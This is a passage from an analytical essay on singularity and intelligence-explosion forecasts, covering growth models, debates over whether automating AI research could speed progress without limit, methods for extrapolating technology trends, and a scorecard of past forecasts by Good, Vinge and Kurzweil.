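Robin Hanson had proposed such a series of jumps two decades earlier. In his account, the world economy has passed through three eras of ordinary exponential growth. Output doubled about every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 900 years when they farmed, and about every 15 years once industry took over. Growth sped up about 250-fold at the first change and 60-fold at the second. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

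Hanson's series does not include a point at which growth becomes infinite. It also predicts steady growth within each era, which matches the past century better than a hyperbola does. But it extrapolates from only two transitions. Hanson said only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within about a century, and the series does not explain what would cause one.

In 2020, David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, added chance to the hyperbolic model. In his version, a larger economy tends to grow faster, but random shocks push its growth above or below that tendency. He fitted the model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and ran it forward many times. The simulated histories reached infinity on different dates, half of them by 2047.

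Roodman did not expect infinite output in 2047, and took the infinity as a sign of instability. When he added natural resources that an economy can use up to the model, the same feedback could also produce a collapse. He also pointed out that growth was faster in the nineteenth century, and slower in recent decades, than his model treated as likely. The model treats each shock as independent of the last, but the slowdown has continued for half a century, which suggests a lasting change rather than bad luck. Falling birth rates are the obvious candidate for the cause.

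### Good's argument in three premises

The loop between people and ideas broke because rich societies stopped turning extra output into extra people. Machines that could do research would restore the loop without requiring population growth. Money would buy computers, the computers would generate ideas, and the ideas would lead to better computers and more money.

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is a version of this loop, and in 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set it out as a formal argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He used "AI" for machines as intelligent as people, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. Leaving out some qualifications, it runs:

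1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also made an exception for "defeaters" in every premise, such as wars, disasters or a decision not to build the machines.

Chalmers also pointed out that Good's explosion requires a more intelligent machine to be proportionately better at designing intelligent machines. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. But if the gain starts at 10 per cent and halves with each generation, even an endless series of generations raises intelligence only about 21 per cent above where it started.

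Chalmers's argument requires only a finite number of sizeable increases in intelligence, not infinite growth. It would still work if intelligence had a ceiling, as long as the ceiling was high enough. But it assumes that "a hundred times as intelligent" means something, and there is no agreed scale on which to check this.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad attacked the argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), disputing the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That would be faster than the decades-long process Chalmers described. Thorstad argued that long-lasting acceleration is so unusual that predicting it requires strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom had not supplied it.

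Human history provides some evidence for both sides. Population growth accelerated for thousands of years, so long acceleration is possible, but it ended when the people driving it changed their behaviour.

Thorstad's main evidence was that ideas get harder to find, a claim supported by falling research productivity in chips and farming. Each generation of machines might therefore have to work harder for a smaller gain. Defenders reply that this isn't decisive by itself, because the number of machine researchers would grow too. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues from past software progress that the growing workforce could outweigh the rising difficulty. Both effects are real, and only measurement can show which is larger.

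He also pointed to bottlenecks. If machines speed up 90 per cent of a research project without limit and people do the remaining 10 per cent at the old pace, the project goes at most ten times faster. If people's share falls to 1 per cent, the maximum rises to a hundredfold. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. In their simulation, machines take over all software research and 5 per cent of research elsewhere, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Like the population formula, the simulation omits whatever would stop growth from becoming infinite.

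He also objected that growth runs into physical limits. Engineers cannot keep shrinking transistors that are already a few dozen atoms across, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. This is a strong objection to endless improvement in hardware, but a weaker one to an explosion in software, which would get more out of existing chips. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so today's AI systems are far from the limits of efficient thought.

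Finally, Thorstad noted that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance. Chess programs gained roughly the same number of rating points each time their hardware doubled. But the rating scale is logarithmic, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by about ten each decade, so whether its progress counts as slow or fast depends on the unit.

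Thorstad's objections give strong reasons to doubt the word "unquestionably" in Good's original sentence, but they don't settle whether research would get easier more quickly than the problems get harder.

### The equation for machine research

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that automating AI research could lead to explosive progress. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They focus on software, where the feedback loop has the shortest delays. A leading AI company employs thousands of researchers. If its AI systems matched experts at about today's running costs, its computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers.

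A month later, with von Foerster's date approaching, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, studied the equation behind this argument. Let A be the quality of AI software. Once machines do all the research, A grows at the rate

dA/dt = c × A^(1+e)

where c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^e. If e is zero, that rate never changes and growth is exponential. If e is negative, growth slows as the software improves. Only if e is positive does each improvement speed up the next in percentage terms, and then A reaches infinity at a finite date. Von Foerster's equation has the same form, with e close to 1.

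The value of e is λ − β, the difference between two opposing effects of better software. Better software amounts to more research labour, which speeds up progress with a strength that economists write as λ. It also means that the easy improvements have already been made, which slows progress with a strength β. Li and colleagues take central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from Chan and colleagues, which gives an e of 0.39. Doubling the quality of the software then multiplies the rate of progress by 2.64 through extra labour and divides it by 2.01 through harder problems, so growth becomes 31 per cent faster.

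In their worked example, software initially improves at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months. Growth speeds up, so the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. Each later doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, so the next three take 3.0, 2.3 and 1.8 months. Continued forever, this pattern would fit infinitely many doublings into just under 17 months.

Li and colleagues say this is an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody has yet automated all AI research. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision. The equation also leaves out the chips needed for experiments, the supply of data, and any limit on how good software can get.

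### How sure is anyone that e is positive?

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. Economists usually expect less than double, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, e would be just below zero and growth would not reach infinity at a finite date. But the past growth of research and its results mostly reveals the ratio of λ to β, not each number separately. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, β falls to 0.72. Then e is 0.28, and the worked example reaches infinity in about 23 months instead of about 17.

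Researchers therefore tend to quote the ratio, which they call r. An explosion requires r to be above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

One of the estimates has a 90 per cent range from about 0.7 to 2.1, which includes both growth that fizzles out and a very fast explosion. Li and colleagues calculated that, under one reasonable way of spreading the probabilities over such a range, there is a 74 per cent chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait for the explosion is about 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years. The average wait is infinite, even though the explosion is certain in all these cases, because the date is centuries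 away when e is barely above zero, and those rare, enormous waits raise the average without limit.

The futurist and novelist Naam reads the data very differently in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away, though he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His calculation concerns fully autonomous machines, so the amount of work people still do today does not fully explain the gap. He agrees with Chan and colleagues that the field needs better data, and Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report it.

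Experiments may matter more than labour. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power, and a million machine researchers would have to share the same chips. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, but that it might if small experiments are a good guide to large models. Nobody knows whether they are at the current frontier, though a company could find out by systematically comparing results from small experiments with those from large models.

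The exponent also depends on people's choices, as population growth did. Li and colleagues consider a company that diverts some of its machine researchers to other work, such as safety. Diverting a constant share only postpones the infinity, but diverting a rising share can remove it. With their central values, the explosion would become ordinary exponential growth if the company diverted 47 per cent of the workforce by the time software is ten times better, and 85 per cent by the time it is a thousand times better. That is a large sacrifice for a company with competitors, but in 1960 it also seemed unlikely that parents would halve the size of their families, as they later did.

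### Why a delay rules out infinity

The equation assumes that every improvement in the software speeds up research instantly. In practice, people or machines first have to train a model, test it and put it to work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one full cycle of improvement the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

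If every round of improvement takes at least a month, a year contains at most twelve rounds. Each round can bring a huge but finite improvement, so the total for the year is also finite. The same is true for any other minimum length, however short. Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period only if their lengths shrink towards zero fast enough.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a loop of this kind in 1985. Suppose machines do the research that doubles computer speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. After four years, there have been infinitely many doublings. This works only if the time per doubling keeps falling toward zero, so the machines would eventually have to design, build and install a new generation of chips in under a second.

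Li and colleagues proved the same result for their own equation. If improved software joins the research effort only after a fixed delay, growth doesn't reach infinity at a finite date, whatever the value of r and however short the delay. Growth is still very fast. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had improved a thousandfold would be a million times better than at the start about six months later, and a trillion times better after another six.

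AI companies already face a delay of about this length. Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or more, but the third doubling in the worked example, from four to eight times the software's starting quality, takes only 2.3 months. Companies can partly get round this by improving a model after its main training or by finding ways to train faster. Ord expects such savings to shorten the rounds until they reach some minimum length, after which growth would still be rapid but would no longer approach infinity.

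Human populations also have a generation time, which von Foerster's equation leaves out. A newborn needs fifteen years or more to become a parent and about as long to have a useful idea. In both cases, the smooth equation works well only while doublings take much longer than a generation.

Even Kurzweil did not expect growth to reach infinity. Ord found that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge, Kurzweil preferred an equation whose growth is faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. He wrote that it is "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world.

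### What the date in the formula means

Some limit must stop growth from following a hyperbolic formula all the way to infinity, but Ord points out that the formula can still be useful before then. If software improved a millionfold along a hyperbola and then levelled off, the hyperbola would have described nearly everything that mattered.

The formula therefore cannot hold past that date, and it may fail long before. Population stopped following von Foerster's curve about half a century early, through millions of decisions about family size. The equation could not have been used to predict this cause, because it included nothing about how many children parents wanted.

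Forecasters can also build the limit into their models from the start. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that, after machines take over AI research, software can become at most between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient. This ceiling rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense, but most of the practical worry remains, because the paper still gives a probability of about 60 per cent that at least three years of progress would happen in one year, and about 20 per cent that at least ten years would.

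Chance makes the timing harder to predict. Li and colleagues replaced smooth progress with separate discoveries that arrive at random. If each discovery improves the software by 1 per cent, the random variation averages out, and in the worked example growth nearly always reaches infinity after 15 to 18 months. If each one doubles the software, the likely range is 10 to 32 months, and the uncertainty stays as large relative to the time remaining.

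An observer would also struggle to recognise the explosion in time. Li and colleagues imagined an observer who sees every discovery as it happens and tries to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth with a 5 per cent error rate. If each discovery improves the software by 1 per cent, this takes six to seven months, with about ten months remaining. If each discovery doubles the software, it takes about 17 months on average, with only one to three months remaining. Real observers would do worse, since companies do not announce every discovery and nobody can measure a discovery's size exactly.

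Near the date, a forecaster could know when the formula will fail and still know very little about how far growth will have gone. In the smooth version of the example, software is a thousand times better than at the start after about 15.5 months and a million times better about a month later. If the forecaster knew only that some limit would stop the process during that month, the final improvement could be anywhere from a thousandfold to a millionfold.

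## How far ahead can a technological trend be extrapolated?

World population growth sped up for thousands of years, then began to slow in the 1960s. A few years earlier, in *The Poverty of Historicism*, Karl Popper had used population as his example when he warned against confusing trends with laws. A scientific law describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold, such as water boiling at 100°C at sea-level pressure in any century. A trend is only a pattern observed over some period, and it lasts as long as the conditions behind it. Popper wrote that a trend that has persisted for thousands of years may change within a decade.

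Popper thought a forecaster could sensibly extrapolate a trend, or extend it beyond the measured data, if the forecaster knew what conditions kept it going and had reason to think they would last. He complained that historicists forget about these conditions because they cannot imagine them changing. By his standard, Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a trend, and one of its conditions is that engineers find a new technology whenever an old one nears its limits.

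### Three questions and three futures

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about AI's future disagree mostly about how history works, and much less about the technology. "Transformationalists" expect AI to match human abilities and change society profoundly, though some call this inevitable and others only likely. Some sceptics, such as Modis, build their own long-run models and get different answers. Others, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu would not estimate AI's effects beyond ten years.

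Fisher and Severini trace the dispute to three questions:

1. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could people tell if they had built it?
2. Over what span of time does it make sense to forecast technology?
3. Will innovation bring exponential growth, steady growth or stagnation?

Anyone with a view on the long-term effects of AI has to answer all three questions, even if only by assuming the answers. Fisher and Severini think science cannot prove any of these answers.

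They develop the last question into three possible futures, depending on whether people can solve problems as fast as new ones hold them up. In the stagnation future, bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, and each advance takes more time and effort than the one before. In the steady state, new ideas keep pace with new bottlenecks. In the singularity, each innovation makes the next one easier, so new ideas come faster than new bottlenecks. The world might also move from one condition to another.

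This scheme is useful, but it blurs the difference between exponential growth and accelerating growth. Ordinary exponential growth fits the steady state, so someone can expect many more decades of exponential growth in computing without expecting a singularity.

Fisher and Severini also discuss an old accusation that belief in the singularity is disguised religious faith. Critics can point to Kurzweil, who has called the singularity humanity's destiny and, when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, answered, "Not yet". But a forecast that resembles a prophecy can still be correct, and anyone can check a claim about the price of computing. The accusation is fairer against people who say the outcome is certain, because past data can't establish certainty.

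The question about time spans is also more open to evidence than Fisher and Severini allow. Researchers can make forecasts using only the data available at a past date, then compare them with what happened.

### Forecasting prices that people already know

Hindcasting tests a forecasting method on past data. A researcher with prices from 1970 to 2000 might use only the figures up to 1985 to forecast the rest, then compare the forecast with the actual prices. This is a much harder test than fitting a curve to all the points, since a flexible enough curve can fit any past data.

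*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas for extrapolating the costs of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. The data covered between 10 and 39 years for each technology, with annual figures. One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which a product's cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, named after an engineer who studied aircraft factories in the 1930s, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

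Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two performed alike because production usually grew exponentially too. If a product gets 20 per cent cheaper with every doubling of total output, and total output doubles every four years, its cost falls by 20 per cent every four years, and nobody can tell from the figures whether experience or the passage of time is responsible. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirmed that forecasts from the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. If production stopped growing, progress would slow down under Wright's law but continue at the same rate under Moore's law.

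Nordhaus proposed a formula that combined time and production. It fitted the years used to fit it well, but its errors on the years withheld for testing were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their comparison. A close fit to past data, including data on milestones and ancient populations, therefore doesn't show that a formula will predict well.

Their own forecast for home solar electricity shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. From data ending in 2009, they expected a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is four times the bottom in 2020 and more than 27 times in 2030.

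Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why errors grow in this way. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. Each shock carries over into later years, so if a shortage of silicon raises the price of solar panels by 20 per cent, the next year's change starts from the higher price. Farmer and Lafond make forecasts by extending the average past change from the latest price.

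This forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, or because a short record gave a misleading average. If the forecast looks τ years ahead and uses m past yearly changes, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from new shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift. With five years of data, misjudging the drift is the larger source of error in any forecast more than five years ahead. The table applies the formula to a technology whose yearly shocks are typically about 10 per cent. Each entry is the factor by which a forecast would typically miss.

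| Years ahead | Using 5 years of data | Using 33 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 10 | 3.1 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model with more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies. None looked more than 20 years ahead, so the last row of the table is outside the range they tested. The errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicts, but they were larger than those in the table because a good year for a technology tends to be followed by another good one. Allowing for this roughly doubles the expected squared error.

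Solar modules cost 82 cents a watt in 2013, and their price had been falling by about 10 per cent a year. Extending that trend for 17 years gives a median forecast of 15 cents for 2030. The model, based on 33 years of data, has a 95 per cent range of about 2 cents to $1.18, with a 5 per cent chance that modules will cost more in 2030 than they did in 2013. By 2024, Chinese factories were selling them for around 10 cents, so the price had fallen faster than the median forecast but stayed inside the range. An investor could have used this forecast, mostly as evidence that prices would fall.

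The results make extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which to leave out. American experts underestimated the cost of nuclear power by a factor of about three for decades. Even among the remaining 53, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be a little slower than forecast.

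They also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks. On their fitted line, a technology whose cost falls by about 10 per cent a year has yearly shocks of roughly 10 per cent, while one whose cost falls by about 40 per cent has shocks of roughly 40 per cent. With 33 years of data, the typical error of the simple formula reaches a factor of two after nearly 30 years for the slower technology and after about three years for the faster one.

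Faster progress shortens the prediction horizon, at least for prices, but it has much less effect on forecasts of dates. If a price is falling by 40 per cent a year, a price forecast that is wrong by a factor of two is wrong by only about 16 months about when the price will reach a given level. At 10 per cent a year, the same error amounts to nearly seven years.

### Where will the curve level off?

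Farmer and Lafond's model has no upper limit, so it cannot help a forecaster who thinks a technology is about to level off. Forecasters usually use an S-curve for that. The standard growth-curve formulas in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods, contain an upper limit and two numbers for the curve's position and shape. Forecasters have to know the limit already or estimate it from the data, and early data contain almost no information about it.

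Two S-curves for the share of a population that uses the internet could both pass through 20 per cent in 1997 and 50 per cent in 2001, roughly as American use did, yet level off at 72 and 92 per cent. They would stand at 10 and 11 per cent in 1995 and at 35 and 34 per cent in 1999, too close for an ordinary survey to distinguish. By 2005 they would have reached 67 and 77 per cent, and the difference would be obvious.

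Modis fitted a curve of this kind in 2005 and expected internet use to settle at around 72 per cent. By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, about 92 per cent of Americans were online. Modis had called his estimate notional and said that new data could change it. The estimate was also reasonable, since about two-thirds of American adults used the internet in 2005 and growth had slowed, so the lower curve fitted better. Smartphones and cheaper connections then brought in many people who had never wanted a computer. The slowdown was the end of one wave of growth, and Modis could not have found the next wave by studying the curve.

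A percentage cannot exceed 100, but nobody knows of a similar maximum for technology as a whole. Fisher and Severini object that people who fit an S-curve to it assume the ceiling they set out to prove. The same objection applies to Kurzweil, who assumes that no ceiling is near when he fits exponential curves.

Sometimes a forecaster can find a trend's ceiling without relying on the trend data. Physicists have calculated that an ordinary silicon solar cell can turn at most about 29 per cent of sunlight into electricity, and the best laboratory cells already exceed 27 per cent. This limit is a much better reason to expect efficiency to level off than any bend in the graph. The limit doesn't apply to the price, which depends on factories and wages as well as physics.

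### How Moore's law lasted

Moore's law is the most famous technological trend to have continued past predictions of its end. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's Blackwell AI processor, in 2024, had 208 billion. The number of transistors grew 90-millionfold in 53 years, doubling about 26 times, or almost exactly once every two years.

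Whether the law still holds depends on what one counts. Blackwell is two very large pieces of silicon joined together, and it sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Moore's original forecast was about the chips with the lowest cost per component, and that cost has fallen much more slowly since the early 2010s. Another trend people used to treat as part of Moore's law, the rise in clock speed, has ended. The clock speed of desktop processors rose about a hundredfold between 1990 and 2004, and in 2000 Intel expected to reach 10 gigahertz by about 2011. But faster chips overheated, and clock speeds have less than doubled since 2004. Engineers kept adding transistors but used them to build several processors on each chip.

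Bloom and colleagues found that companies had kept Moore's law going by hiring ever more researchers, though Fisher and Severini cite this research as evidence of the law's end. The trend also lasted because customers bought enough of each generation of chips to pay for the next, even as the price of an advanced factory rose to around $20 billion and all but three companies gave up trying to make the most advanced chips.

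Moore's law also depended on people believing it would continue. From the 1990s, the chip industry published a roadmap of the improvements it expected over the next fifteen years. Makers of lenses, chemicals and machine tools used it to decide what to have ready and when, and chip companies tried to beat it because they assumed their rivals would. Because Moore's law served partly as a schedule, its regularity is a poor guide to what to expect in fields that don't have one.

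### Forecasts that people wrote down

Measured trends cover only a small part of what people want to know about the future. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. They included home computers and pocket telephones, but also human hibernation, undersea colonies and artificial moons to light the night. Richard Albright had a panel of experts assess the list in 2002, and they judged that fewer than half of the forecasts had come true in time. Wise had found much the same for predictions made between 1890 and 1940.

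But the panel judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts about computing and communications correct, against fewer than half in every other field. Albright thought these forecasts did better because they rested on long, steady declines in the cost of components. Kahn and Wiener had no comparable trend to extend for hibernation. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that *MIT Technology Review* has a poor record of naming breakthrough technologies. It suggests that forecasters would do better to watch components that are already improving rapidly, such as microprocessors and memory chips, and ask what they will soon make affordable.

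Other old forecasts have had mixed results. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by three science-fiction writers. Of the predictions it could judge, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got a little under half right, and Robert Heinlein about a quarter. These percentages are hard to compare because a writer who predicts that people will still drive cars will score better than one who predicts a Moon base. Scorers also have to leave out predictions that are too vague to judge. Perone quotes Popper's remark that prophets run little risk of being exposed because they can always retreat to less sweeping claims.

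Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by asking experts for probabilities on questions with clear answers. By 2005 he had collected about 28,000 forecasts on politics and economics from 284 people. Those who explained most things with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many ideas, and they did worst on long-range questions in their own field. Tetlock did not test forecasts of technology, but people who believe that a single curve governs all of history are also explaining most things with one big idea.

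### A clear trend with unclear consequences

A forecaster who had known the future price of solar panels exactly would still have had trouble predicting that Pakistan would import about 17 gigawatts of them in 2024, equal to more than a third of the capacity of all its power stations. Electricity from the grid had become expensive and unreliable, so households and factories bought their own panels. This left the grid with fewer customers to share its fixed costs. To foresee this, the forecaster would have needed to know about Pakistani electricity tariffs as well as the price of panels.

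One closely watched trend in AI is the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

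The choice of doubling time makes a large difference even over a short period. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole record and 131 days since 2023. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the three estimates give these horizons:

| Doubling time | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 100 hours | 350 hours |
| 131 days | 190 hours | 1,300 hours |
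| 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |

By the end of 2028, the best models would complete tasks that take a person about two months of full-time work if the slowest estimate is right, and about sixteen months if the fastest is.

According to the research group Epoch AI, AI ability began to improve faster on several measures in 2024, around the release of models trained to reason step by step before answering. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have underestimated the models of 2026. Epoch AI adds that the speed-up may not apply to work that is harder to check than mathematics and programming.

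Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure because METR needs tasks that the best models fail about half the time. By January, few tasks in its collection were hard enough. Longer tasks are expensive to create, since skilled people have to spend days on each, so the estimates have become very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a model whose horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

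The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both, allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the growth rate is unaffected, and at the current pace a factor of 2.3 equals only a little over four months of progress. The reanalysis could not rule out one error that would change the growth rate. METR might have hired more capable people for the harder tasks, and they would have finished those tasks sooner than the people who did the easy ones would have.

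Even if the horizon were measured well, its meaning for real work would remain uncertain. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark with records of AI use inside two leading companies. At OpenAI, after he adjusted the figures for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, AI completed 80 per cent of tasks that took people about 16 minutes. At Google, the equivalent was about 9 minutes. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows a company's software can finish a task up to ten times faster.

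A constant 33-fold gap would not matter for long, because it is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. His evidence is that the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the trend implied between June and October 2026. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence, but if he is right, METR's curve could continue for years and people still couldn't use it to predict when AI will be able to do their jobs.

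METR looked for this kind of gap by including tasks that call for judgement, whose answers a computer cannot check automatically, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can mark the answers, but they cannot do this for the choice of a research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. A forecast that AI will soon take over research therefore needs evidence about judgement as well as a continuing trend on METR's chart.

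### Does competition keep the trend going?

Popper wanted forecasters to name the conditions that keep a trend going. In 1993 Vinge named competition, which gave him a reason to expect the trend to continue even if many people wanted to stop it. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a government which banned it would only ensure that someone else got there first. Ten years earlier, he had been more certain that the singularity would come than of how it would happen.

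Fisher and Severini reply that the belief in inevitability contributes to the race. If advanced AI does become inevitable, they argue, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A company has little to gain by holding back if it expects its rivals to build a dangerous system whatever it does, but it might prefer to wait if it expected them to wait too. Either expectation comes true if every company shares it. The current race is therefore consistent with both views, since companies would race whether they had no alternative or only thought so.

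Competition does not always keep a trend going. In the 1960s Britain and France, the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build supersonic airliners, and airlines reserved more than a hundred before any had been built. Congress cancelled the American project in 1971, the Soviet airliner carried passengers for less than a year, and only 14 Concordes entered service. The aircraft burned too much fuel and made too much noise to succeed, even though people believed in their future. AI developers already have large revenues and hundreds of millions of customers, so Vinge's argument is stronger for AI than it would have been for supersonic flight.

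Rivals have also sometimes agreed to stop. Fisher and Severini hope that doubt about inevitability will give governments room to act, but a competitor also has to know that the others have stopped. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, both building defences against nuclear missiles, signed a treaty that restricted each to a few sites. Each could check on the other by satellite. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew.

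## How have the forecasts of believers and sceptics turned out?

Every singularity forecast whose date has passed has been wrong. But the most often quoted dates have not arrived yet, and sceptics have also made mistakes.

### The dates people set

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Thought reaches the limit of its possibilities | 1921, or about 2025 | Wrong |
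| Von Foerster's group, 1960 | World population approaches infinity | 13 November 2026 | Wrong |
| Good, 1962 | Machines start an explosive development in science | 1978 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Broderick, 1997 | The singularity | About 2050, perhaps 2030 | Open |
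| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

Adams's forecast for his second date has not come true, even though the date fell in the middle of the AI boom. He expected thought to reach its limit, but new ideas have kept coming, some of them now from AI systems that solve open problems in mathematics.

Good's forecasts were far too early. By 2000 a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but no machine could hold an ordinary conversation. There is still no machine that outdoes the cleverest people at every intellectual activity, so his guess of 1978 was at least 48 years early. His 1965 forecast should be judged less harshly because he said only that the machine was more likely than not, and even an event with a 60 per cent chance of happening fails to happen four times in ten.

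Vinge said people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. If someone builds a superhuman mind in 2028 by scaling up the same methods, his supporters could argue that the means existed in time. His forecast that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030 is a clearer test. Eleven years into that period, the New York Times reporter John Markoff (2016) wrote that most AI researchers still discounted an intelligence explosion. Vinge had also said that hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s if no singularity was coming. Clock speeds did level off, but computing power per dollar kept rising.

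Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 will be unusually easy to check. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges could not reliably tell it from a person in conversation. Under their rules, three judges interview the computer and three people for two hours each. His forecast of a singularity in 2045 will be harder to judge, because he defined it as a period of rapid change with no sharp boundary.

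### Was Kurzweil right 86 per cent of the time?

Kurzweil also made many predictions for nearer dates, and these are the best evidence of how far to trust the two that remain. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", together 86 per cent of the total. He judged 17 partly correct and three wrong.

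Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, organised independent gradings. For his *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers marked 172 statements about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, was harsher, rating 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false.

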